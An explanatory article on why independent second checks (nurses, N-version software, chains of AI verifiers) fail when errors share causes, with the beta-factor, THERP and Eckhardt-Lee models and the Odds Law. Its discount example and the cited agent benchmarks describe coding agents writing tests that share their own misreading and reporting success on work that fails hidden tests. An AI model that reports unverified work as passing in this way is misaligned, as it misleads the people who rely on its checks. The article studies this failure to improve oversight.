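# Independent second checks and shared errors in human and AI work

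## What a second check is and what independence means

A second check looks for errors in a piece of work after its author considers it finished and before anyone relies on it. Hospitals ask a second nurse to confirm certain high-risk doses before patients receive them. Software companies test new code and have a colleague read it, and now that AI models write much of that code, they also use AI models to check it. The value of a second check depends on how often it catches what the first person or program missed, which depends on how much the two tend to miss the same things.

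Suppose a nurse has an order for 5 units of insulin and by mistake draws up 50. She shows a colleague the syringe and the vial and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" She has already told him the answer, so he sees the 5 units he expects and agrees. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives her question as an example of a check that does not work.

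Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, has to write a program that discounts orders over £100. It misreads this as £100 or more and writes the program that way. It then writes a test that checks whether an order of exactly £100 gets the discount, the test passes, and the agent reports success. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes code and tests of this sort as "mutually consistent and jointly wrong". The problem never arose in that paper's own experiment, because the agent's programs were all correct, but it did in *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten coding agents 73 programming tasks in several stages and graded every stage with tests the agents could not see. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound work and passed its own tests, which addressed every stated criterion, but failed the hidden tests.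 Faulty logic or a misread requirement accounted for 54% of these failures.

### Doers, checkers and misses

The doer is whoever produces a piece of work, and the checker is whoever examines it for errors. Either may be a person or a model, and the same one can do both, as the coding agent did. A check's detection rate is the share of actual errors it catches, and its miss rate is the share it misses. A check that catches 70 out of 100 errors has a miss rate of 30%.

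A checker can reject correct work or accept wrong work. The second error is a false acceptance, which is the one the nurse's colleague made. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests before writing a program and then revise both together. This improved the agent's results, but most of the remaining failures were false acceptances, in which the program passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's existing tests, which the agent had never seen.

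A false rejection blocks correct work. When Sion and April counted every test that one of their AI checkers had written, the checker blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. A fault in the software that ran the tests caused many of these blocks, but 8 remained after the researchers corrected for it. Reporting a detection rate without the false rejections makes a checker look better than it is, because a checker that rejected everything would catch every error.

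The denominator of a percentage also matters. Wang and colleagues found that, among stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 47% failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. This is the share of accepted work that was wrong. The miss rate is the share of faulty stages that had ended with the agent's own tests passing, which is about 70% on the same data.

Now take 1,000 errors and two checks, each with a miss rate of 30%. The first check leaves 300 errors. If the second checker's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 30% of these 300, as it would of any others, and 90 errors survive both checks:

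0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

If instead the two checkers miss exactly the same errors, the second catches none of the 300, and 30% survive. Each checker's miss rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by measuring each checker separately.

The conditional miss rate shows how independent the two checks are. It is the chance that the second check misses an error that the first missed. This is 30% when the misses are unrelated and 100% when they are identical. Multiplying the first check's miss rate by the conditional miss rate gives the share of errors that get past both checks. If the conditional miss rate is 65%, for example, 195 of the 1,000 errors get through.

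The degree of dependence expresses the same thing on a scale from 0% to 100%. If *m* is the second check's ordinary miss rate and *c* its conditional miss rate, then

degree of dependence = (*c* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

Here 65% is halfway between 30% and 100%, so the degree of dependence is 50%. The conditional miss rate can also fall below 30% if the second checker is good at catching the errors the first tends to miss. At 10%, only 30 errors would get past both checkers.

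Similar reasoning applies to a doer and a single checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes comparing how often a checker misses the doer's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. If the first rate is higher, the two share weaknesses. On this account, independence is a property of the pair, so the same checker may be independent of one doer and share weaknesses with another.

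### Two meanings of independence

People use the word "independent" for two different things. Procedural independence means that the checker works without the doer's answer or reasoning. Statistical independence means that the checker's misses are unrelated to the doer's errors. A hospital or a company can require procedural independence by writing a rule, but it can only find out whether a check is statistically independent by counting errors and misses.

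Hospital guidance mostly defines independence by procedure. ISMP asks for two people to check separately, neither knowing the other's result. The opposite is a primed check, in which the person who did the task first tells the checker what to expect, as the nurse with the insulin did. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that everyday practice ranges from one to the other, so a record that two nurses checked a dose does not show that they checked it independently.

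Some tasks do not allow full procedural independence. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, distinguish producing a figure from comparing two pieces of information. A second nurse can count the pills or calculate the dose without seeing the first nurse's figure, write down her own, and only then compare the two. But if her task is to compare a label with a prescription, she has to read one before the other, and the first creates an expectation about the second. A good procedure, such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, can weaken that expectation but cannot remove it.

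Even if the hospital gets the procedure right and the two nurses work entirely apart, they may still make the same mistake because of something outside them both, such as a badly designed label. ISMP distinguishes these errors from those that arise within one person, such as a slip in a calculation. A colleague who redoes the calculation will rarely repeat the slip, but one who reads the same confusing label may well misread it too. When one cause makes several safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

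Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a failure of this kind in a project that compared two public registers of objects in Earth orbit. The project computed each of seven counts twice, using two programs written in different languages, with different data structures and no access to each other's answers. The programs agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst error was in the number of objects for which the registers disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit. Both programs found 932, but a later reading of the objects' full histories gave 220. Both had loaded the same definitions of one register's status codes, which counted a spacecraft as still in orbit if its record ended with a docking, even if it had since returned to Earth.

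Rovai then showed the faulty code to three AI models from Anthropic and asked for a second program to verify the count. Some versions of the request insisted that the second program be independent. In 72 of 75 trials, the new program again returned 932. None of these checks had even procedural independence, because the models could see the faulty code.

Software engineers have long made this distinction. In *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, Littlewood (2002) pointed out that two programs developed independently will not fail independently, since an input that is difficult for one team is likely to be difficult for another. He still considered diversity good, but he objected to multiplying the programs' failure rates as though the programs had nothing in common.

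### The ladder of AI checks

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step until it judges the task complete. The model works from its context, the record of the job so far. According to *Best practices*, in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, this record holds every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command. A session is one continuous record. A fresh session starts without the old record but uses the same model.

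A model family is a group of models from one developer or built on one base model, and its members are sibling models. Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are siblings. When a model checks its own output, in the same session or a fresh one, the check is a self-review. When it checks the output of a different model, the check is a cross-model review. The available checks form a rough ladder, from the one in which doer and checker have most in common to the one in which they have least:

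| Check | What doer and checker still have in common |
|---|---|
| Same session | The model, its training and the whole record of the job, including the doer's reasons |
| Fresh session of the same model | The model and its training |
| Sibling model | The developer or the base model, and usually much of the training |
| Another developer's model | Typically much of the public text from which both learned |
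| Test or tool outside any model | Whatever reading of the requirement went into the test |

A model that checks its work in the same session has much the same problem as the primed nurse. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the earlier choices remain in the context and agreement is "the easy continuation". A fresh session removes the doer's account of its own work. Developers already work this way. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* include having one Claude write a plan and a second Claude review it.

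A fresh checker knows only what someone gives it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) therefore asks separately whether the checker sees the original request or only the finished work. In the discount example, a checker that sees only the program cannot know whether the customer wanted "over £100" or "£100 or more", however capable it is and whoever built it.

Switching to another developer's model for the check changes the training procedure and may change the mistakes. Song cautions that it doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. The switch also changes the checker's ability, so a less capable model might share fewer of the doer's misses and still catch fewer errors overall.

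The last rung consists of tools such as code analysers, and formal proofs that a program meets its specification. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of error they cover, these do not have the blind spots that one trained model shares with another. A blind spot is a kind of error that a given checker almost never catches, however many times it checks. A test belongs on this rung only if its expected answer also comes from outside the model. The agent's £100 test ran as ordinary software with no AI in it, but it was worthless as a check on the requirement because its expected answer came from the agent's own misreading. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, raises the same worry about automatic checks in general, since a model now often writes both the work and the code that checks it.

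People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some think separate checks multiply their protection, so organisations should add them and keep the checker from seeing the doer's answer. Sceptics reply that doer and checker usually share the causes of their errors, so the second check mostly repeats the first and makes wrong work seem safer than it is. A more modest view is that a second check need not be independent, as long as it catches enough of what the first one missed to justify the effort.

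## The case for adding independent checks

The idea that separate checks multiply their protection comes from engineering. Engineers call a system redundant when it has more parts than it needs, so that it keeps working if one fails. Suppose a pump breaks down on 1 day in 100. A plant with two such pumps, either of which can do the whole job, loses both on 1 day in 10,000 if the breakdowns are independent. A second ordinary pump usually costs far less than a single pump that fails a hundred times less often.

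People reasoned this way about calculation long before electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people who calculated for a living. Lardner thought the check would be stronger if these people used different methods.

Hospitals in the United States adopted independent second checks in the 1960s, hoping that a second nurse would catch the first one's medication errors. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to engineers' ideas about redundancy. She wants hospitals to stop requiring it and points out that it spread around the world before anyone tested whether it worked on the wards.

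### Two people working separately

ISMP supports independent checks on the principle that two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. If a pharmacist misplaces a decimal point in a chemotherapy dose, a nurse who recalculates it from the original order will probably get a different figure, and the disagreement exposes the error. ISMP adds that people find other people's errors more easily than their own, since someone checking a drug they prepared tends to see what they meant to prepare.

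ISMP Canada's bulletin *Réduire le risque d'incidents ou d'accidents liés à la médication* (2005) describes two errors that independent checks caught. Both involved pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. In one case, the order was for 0.2 mg doses of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, but the nurse set the pump to give 2 mg. A second nurse checked the settings independently and prevented a tenfold overdose. In the other, someone had loaded the pump with morphine instead of the prescribed drug.

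The bulletin then gives a calculation based on research that found people catch about 95% of the errors in other people's work. If 5% of tasks go wrong and the checker misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of tasks, or 1 in 400, end in an uncaught error. ISMP makes the same calculation from a starting rate of 10%, which falls to 0.5%. But 95% is a favourable figure. In one of the studies that ISMP lists, a second person caught 58% of drug errors during anaesthesia. At that rate, 10% would fall only to 4.2%.

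ISMP's first condition for its advice is that the person who did the task must not share the answer with the checker. For checks at the bedside, ISMP Canada says the second nurse should read the settings directly from the pump before anyone tells her or shows her what the doctor ordered. If she reads out 2 mg and then sees an order for 0.2 mg, she notices the difference.

Hospitals should also use these checks selectively. ISMP recommends them for a few tasks where an error could do great harm, such as giving intravenous insulin, opioids or chemotherapy, but not for every drug on its own list of high-risk medicines. Nurses with too many checks lack the time to do them properly. Pharmacy Times (2003) warns that too many checkpoints weaken the process and may let errors through.

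A hospital therefore has to decide what each check is for. ISMP gives the example of a cancer ward where the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated a patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. Another nurse's calculation would add little. It would be more useful to check that the patient is due this drug on this day of the treatment cycle, which may otherwise go unchecked. ISMP also prefers barcode scanners to people for confirming the drug, dose and patient. It held to this position in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, its reply to a 2019 review that had found too little evidence for double-checking.

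### Separate teams and a vote

Redundancy is harder to achieve in software than in hardware. If a computer has three identical processors and one burns out, the other two can outvote it. Software faults are design mistakes, and as Avizienis points out, copying a program also copies its mistakes. Three copies would all give the same wrong answer, so a vote would not catch the error.

In 1975, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Avizienis began developing a solution in which separate teams write the same program. He called it N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. The teams work from one specification, which states what the program must do but leaves them as much freedom as possible in how to do it. Where practical, they use different algorithms, programming languages and tools. Another program then runs the versions together and compares their results at agreed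 points. If there are only two versions, it can detect a disagreement and perhaps shut the system down safely, but it needs at least three to take the majority's answer and continue.

Much of the method is keeping the teams apart. Avizienis worried about "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake could reach two versions. A leak could come from a casual conversation, an error in a shared manual or a faulty compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run). His rules forbid the teams to communicate with one another. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which records every exchange so that it can look for a leak if two versions later turn out to have related faults.

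If the versions fail independently, the risk falls steeply. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, any given pair fails together on 1 input in a million. Three versions make three pairs, so the majority fails on about 3 inputs in a million. With five versions, three must fail on the same input for the majority to fail, which happens about once in 100 million inputs. Avizienis was also optimistic because two teams that made related mistakes might still write programs different enough to produce different wrong answers, which would not form a majority.

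He also suggested that developers might get higher reliability at lower cost by combining versions that had not gone through formal testing, as Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Aircraft makers were using diverse designs by 1990, when Avizienis listed the flight control computers of the Boeing 737-300 and of Airbus airliners among the few systems with both diverse hardware and diverse software.

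### The Odds Law

Developers now arrange AI models in a similar way. One model produces an answer, which goes through several checks, and the system returns it only if it passes them all. Otherwise, the model tries again. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for how reliable the returned answers will be.

The formula uses two rates for each check. The true-accept rate, *a*, is the chance that the check accepts a correct answer. The miss rate, *m*, which Aksu calls the false-acceptance rate, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For a useful check, *a* is larger than *m*.

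Suppose the model's answers are right with probability *p*. The odds that an answer is right are then *p* / (1 − *p*), so that a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Now run one check. The chance that an answer is right and passes is *p* × *a*, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − *p*) × *m*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the odds among the answers that pass as the ratio of these two chances:

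odds after = (*p* × *a*) / ((1 − *p*) × *m*) = odds before × (*a* / *m*).

So passing a check multiplies the odds by *a* / *m*. A second check of the same quality multiplies them by *a* / *m* again, and so on. Multiplication becomes addition when we take logarithms, so after *k* checks

log-odds after = log-odds before + *k* × ln(*a* / *m*).

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a simple case. The model is right half the time, and each check catches 70% of errors and never rejects correct work, so *a* is 1, *m* is 0.3 and each check multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If the model produces 1,000 answers, the numbers come out as follows:

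| Checks passed | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 500 | 45 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 500 | 13.5 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.2 | 99.8% |

Five mediocre checks have turned a coin toss into an answer that is wrong about once in 400 times. Every two further checks would cut the remaining errors about elevenfold, so a system could reach almost any level of reliability with a modest number of checks. The law appeals to people who build AI systems mainly because it lets them use a fairly good checker, rather than an excellent one, if they can repeat the check independently enough times.

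Real checks also reject some correct work. In Aksu's example, the model is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by four, and after five checks 99.9% of accepted answers are right. But only about a third of correct answers pass all five checks, so the model makes five or six attempts, on average, for each answer the system returns.

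Even so, Aksu finds that this takes far fewer calls than asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. He estimates that such a vote would need about 1,400 attempts to match the reliability that the model and its checkers reach in a few dozen calls. The 1,400 comes from a cautious formula, and a closer calculation gives roughly 950, which is still far more than a few dozen. A check that accepts correct answers four times as often as wrong ones provides much more information than another vote from a model that is right 55% of the time.

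In a simulation from Aksu's companion report, *Maestro Order* (2026), three strong checks raised reliability from 55% to 99.8%, as the law predicts. The simulated checks erred independently, so the result confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how often real checks err together.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The law is of little use without a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual argument that a model can do this, even when a similar model gets the task wrong half the time, is that checking an answer often takes less skill or effort than producing it.

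A Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, is easier to check than to find. Finding one in a large network can take a very long search, and no known method is fast for every network. A checker only has to confirm that each step of a proposed route follows an existing link and that no point is missing or repeated. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that small language models trained on pairs of proposed routes, one valid and one invalid, learned to tell them apart without learning to find valid routes.

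Questions of fact are different, because the answer gives no help to a checker that works from memory. If a model answers that someone signed a treaty in 1871, the checker has to know the date, and if it knew the date it could have answered the question itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the language model Qwen-2 was no better at checking than at answering on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The paper attributes this result to the facts being widely covered, and argues that models do have some advantage in checking facts more generally. A checker that can look up the treaty is in a much better position, because it doesn't have to rely on memory.

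A checker also needs to know what counts as correct. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses AI judges to grade mathematics, and their job is much easier than the solver's because they are given the correct answer or a full solution that the model under test does not have. Most work comes without an answer key, so someone has to write down what a correct result would look like, which is the step where the coding agent in the discount example went wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that this step requires producing something from scratch, so a model that is good at checking against a standard may still be poor at writing one.

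### The premise of statistical independence

The arguments from ISMP, Avizienis and Aksu all depend on errors being unrelated, but at different points. ISMP Canada's figure of 1 in 400 involves only one check. If the 95% detection rate came from the same nurses' real errors, the calculation would hold even if nurse and checker shared weaknesses, because those would already have lowered the rate. But one of the studies that ISMP cites for 95% measured how often checkers found errors planted by researchers. To apply that figure on a ward, a hospital has to assume that its nurses' own errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

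For software, Avizienis conjectured that keeping the teams independent would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". The calculation for three or five versions requires a stronger assumption, because two teams could rarely make the same mistake and still do so far more often than once in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson object that nobody can test a phrase like "not likely", but they consider statistical independence precise enough to test, and they tested it with 27 versions of one program.

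Under the Odds Law, reaching 99.8% requires each check after the first to be as likely to catch an error that all the earlier checks missed as one that no check has examined. Han identifies this statistical independence as the key assumption, and also derives a version of the law for checks that err together.

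## The case that shared causes defeat repeated checks

The calculation for the two pumps leaves out anything that can stop both at once. If both run off the same power line, a power cut stops both. If a technician fitted the wrong seal to one pump, he probably fitted it to the other. These failures may be only a small share of each pump's failures, but a spare pump gives no protection against them.

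Four models from different fields and decades all imply that when safeguards share some of their causes of failure, adding more of the same kind soon stops helping, because what still gets through is mostly what they all miss. One model is for machines, one for people, one for separately written programs and one for long series of AI checks.

### Failures that hit every unit at once

The oldest of the four is the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing it in 1975 and think it may be the most common approach across industries. An engineer who uses it divides each unit's failures into two groups. A fraction β, the beta factor, comes from shared causes and hits every unit at once. The rest hit one unit at a time, independently. If *Q* is the chance that any one unit is out of order, then

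P(both fail) = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that the two units happen to fail separately at the same time. For the pumps, *Q* is 0.01. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, β is 0.1 and the chance of losing both is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108.

So the plant loses both pumps on about 1 day in 925, rather than the 1 day in 10,000 calculated by multiplying the two pumps' failure rates. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each pump's failures but more than nine-tenths of the double failures.

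A third pump reduces the risk by only about 7%, from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because it shrinks the second term almost to nothing but leaves the first unchanged. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would cut the risk by a factor of 100. With the shared cause, no number of further pumps can bring the risk below β*Q*, or 1 day in 1,000.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term, β*Q*, stays the same however many units a system has and however many must work, so a safety system that needs one working sensor out of two has the same β*Q* as one that needs two out of three. This is because the formula assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. That assumption is too pessimistic for causes that sometimes leave a unit working, and in those cases the formula understates the value of a third unit. Engineers have since developed models in which a shared cause can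 disable only some of the units.

The same formula gives a smaller effect for two weak checks. If each misses 30% of errors and a tenth of those misses are shared, together they miss 10.3% of errors, compared with 9% if they were independent. Someone using only two checks would barely notice the difference. But ten such checks would still miss 3% of errors, while ten independent ones would miss about 6 in a million.

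Engineers distinguish two parts of a shared cause. The root cause is whatever makes a unit fail, and the coupling factor is what the units share that exposes them all to it. For example, two pressure sensors may take their readings through the same small opening in a pipe. If solids block the opening, both sensors fail. The blockage is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors that Rausand and Lundteigen list include shared design, software, maintenance staff, written procedures and physical environment.

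The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Filtering out the solids would prevent the blockage, whereas giving each sensor its own opening would keep one working if the other became blocked. Likewise, when two nurses misread a badly designed label, the hospital can redesign the label or have the second nurse confirm the drug another way.

Engineers estimate β from failure records if they have enough of them, and otherwise from expert judgement or a checklist, because nobody can derive it from first principles. In Humphreys's 1987 checklist, an expert grades a system on eight points, such as how well the units are separated and how alike they are, and the grades give a β between about 0.1% and 30%. Procedures carry the most weight, ahead of physical separation. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors.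 Critics find many of its questions ambiguous and its scores arbitrary.

Even with β at 1%, the bottom of that range, the plant would lose both pumps about twice as often as multiplication predicts. Common-cause failure remains a standard part of nuclear risk analysis, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) includes it among its main topics.

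### Errors that lead to further errors

Nuclear plants also rely on operators, who may fail two tasks in a row for the same reason. In 1983, Swain and Guttmann set out a way of calculating this risk, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst starts with *k*, the chance that an operator would fail the second task if it had nothing to do with the first. She then considers how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the operator fails the second task, given that the first has failed:

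| Level of dependence | Chance of failing the second task | If *k* = 0.001 | If *k* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.335 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.40 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with low dependence, an operator who normally fails a task once in 1,000 attempts fails it about once in 20 after an earlier error, which is 50 times as often. Low dependence makes little difference for someone who already fails 30% of the time. Dependence therefore takes more value away from a very good second check than from a mediocre one.

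Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are really one. If *d* is the degree of dependence, then

chance of failing the second task = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*.

At the five levels, *d* is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. It is the same degree of dependence defined earlier for checks, with the formula rearranged.

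Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these percentages. They recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from experiments by counting how many people failed a first action and how many of those also failed a second. Their participants were students who had to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified simulator. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on it.

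Yang and Park estimate the degree of dependence for eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials for each pair. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above THERP's moderate level. Yang and Park conclude that no single level can describe how people's errors depend on one another.

The samples are too small for these estimates to replace the old ones. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student, who failed both actions, and the other comes from two students. All eight pairs also had at least one trial in which both actions failed, and a pair with no such trial would have given an estimate of zero.

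The value of *k* is another weakness. Yang and Park assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in the experiment, so they could not measure an uninfluenced failure rate and took 0.001 from another method. The students failed the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials, which suggests that their uninfluenced failure rate was far above 0.001. In the pair with the lowest estimate, 20% of those who failed the first action also failed the second. If students would have failed the second action 20% of the time anyway, the degree of dependence for that pair would be zero.

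The study also tested six possible coupling factors. The estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the control interface, which is consistent with a shared interface coupling errors. But it was 28 points higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest this is because diagnosing a problem and then acting on the diagnosis are one continuous task. They describe the analysis as preliminary, and the six factors explained only 36.5% of the variation.

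Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, give a psychological explanation of why one failure leads to another. SPAR-H is simpler than THERP but borrows its levels. An operator who understands the situation but turns the wrong switch has made a slip, which doesn't make her more likely to fail the next task. If she has misdiagnosed the situation, she has made a mistake and will probably keep acting on the wrong diagnosis. The coding agent that misread "over £100" made a mistake in this sense, which is why the error reappeared in its test.

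According to Whaley and Kelly, new information breaks this kind of dependence. It may be an alarm or a colleague's fresh view, but it has to change how the operator understands the situation. If he explains it away, the dependence remains. A long delay or a change of crew may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a wrong assumption.

Whaley and Kelly also warn analysts against finding dependence everywhere. Swain and Guttmann assumed dependence by default for small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. For larger groups of tasks, Whaley and Kelly consider it the exception and want analysts to identify a specific reason for it, such as misleading feedback or a situation that closely resembles a familiar one.

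### Hard cases defeat separate teams

Avizienis kept his programming teams apart so that no misunderstanding could pass from one to another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separating teams is not enough to make their programs fail independently.

Suppose everyone who might have written the program produced a version of it. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of these versions that fail on it. Most inputs are easy, so θ(*x*) is zero or close to it, but some are hard and many versions fail on them. If we choose two programmers at random who never communicate, each of their versions fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*). Because the choices are independent, the chance that both versions fail on *x* is θ(*x*)².

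The overall chance of a double failure is the average of this over all the inputs that the program will meet:

P(two fail) = mean of θ².

Anyone who multiplied the two versions' overall failure rates would get (mean of θ)². These are different quantities. The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, the standard measure of how much a quantity varies, so

P(two fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

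The variance in difficulty is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so separately written versions will on average fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates would suggest.

Suppose no version fails on 98% of inputs, but half of all versions fail on each of the other 2%. Any one version then fails on 1% of inputs, on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of inputs. In fact, both fail on 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times as often. If the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second version has a 50% chance of failing on it too. The failures overlap because parts of the problem were hard for everyone, even though the programmers did not copy from each other or use the same faulty manual.

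The same reasoning applies to checkers. If some errors are hard for any reader to notice, two readers will both tend to miss them, even if they work in separate rooms.

Whether versions fail independently depends on how much inputs vary in difficulty, not on how rarely each version fails. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a distribution of difficulty they considered reasonable, in which a single version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs caused only a tenth of the versions to fail. If the versions were independent, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With the assumed differences in difficulty, it fell by a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if they were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs,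 so these figures show how large the effect could be. Knight and Leveson's test with 27 programs soon provided evidence that programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

Extra versions can even raise the failure rate. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single version has a 60% chance of failing on it, but a majority vote among three has a 65% chance, and a vote among a large number is almost certain to fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose as more were added. They proved that voting helps on average if no input causes more than half of the possible versions to fail, but an average failure rate below 50% does not guarantee that voting helps.

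Their theorem describes an average over many possible pairs of programmers, so a particular pair may do much better. Two versions might fail on entirely different inputs. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods, for whom different inputs may be hard. The variance then gives way to the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

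P(two fail) = (mean of θ for method A) × (mean of θ for method B) + covariance.

If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. This is possible in principle when the methods differ, but versions from separate teams that use the same method will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent ones would.

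Besides difficulty, separate teams share a specification, which Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* identifies as a major source of shared faults. In an experiment with three versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification, so it had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults.

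In another experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote similar programs, and every fault the researchers found by comparing them came from a gap or ambiguity in the requirements. The teams did not always misread the requirements in the same way. Five of the faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two.

Bishop also describes a less obvious cause, error masking. Suppose a program should raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds. When one condition holds, the alarm goes off even if the program miscalculates another. The mistake shows only on inputs where none of the conditions holds, and these inputs are the same for every version. If they make up a tenth of all inputs, two versions with unrelated mistakes will fail together about ten times as often as the product of their failure rates, because both can fail only on that tenth.

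### Errors that survive many checks

We can use the variance to work out how often two versions fail together, but a developer may run five or ten AI checks on an answer. Han extends the reasoning to any number of checks.

Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. It is low for obvious errors and high for subtle ones. A wrong answer gets past *n* checks with probability αⁿ, so the share of all wrong answers that get through is the mean of αⁿ, or the *n*th moment of α. For two checks, this equals the variance of α plus the square of its mean, which is Eckhardt and Lee's result again.

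Even when the checker is equally good each time, later checks miss a larger share of errors because earlier ones leave mostly hard errors behind. Imagine 1,000 errors, half of them easy to spot, with a 10% chance of getting past each check, and half hard, with a 50% chance. The first check misses 30% of them, leaving 50 easy errors and 250 hard ones. The second leaves 130 errors, 125 of them hard, instead of the 90 expected if the checks were independent. The third misses almost half of those 130.

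Now return to the model that is right half the time and whose checker catches 70% of errors and never rejects correct work. Han supposes that the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3. For a pair of checks this correlation equals the degree of dependence, so 0.3 lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. The second check misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the errors that the first one missed. From 500 right and 500 wrong answers, Han's formula gives these results:

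| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if checks are independent | Wrong answers left at correlation 0.3 | Miss rate of the latest check | Share right at correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 30% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 76.5 | 51% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 47.7 | 62% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 24.5 | 74% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 9.1 | 86% | 98.2% |

After one check, the correlation makes no difference. After five, the Odds Law predicts that 99.8% of accepted answers are right, but with the correlation the figure is 95.3%. Wrong answers are then about 20 times as common as predicted, and after ten checks they are about 3,000 times as common. These figures come from a formula, and Han chose the correlation of 0.3 as an illustration without measuring it on real models.

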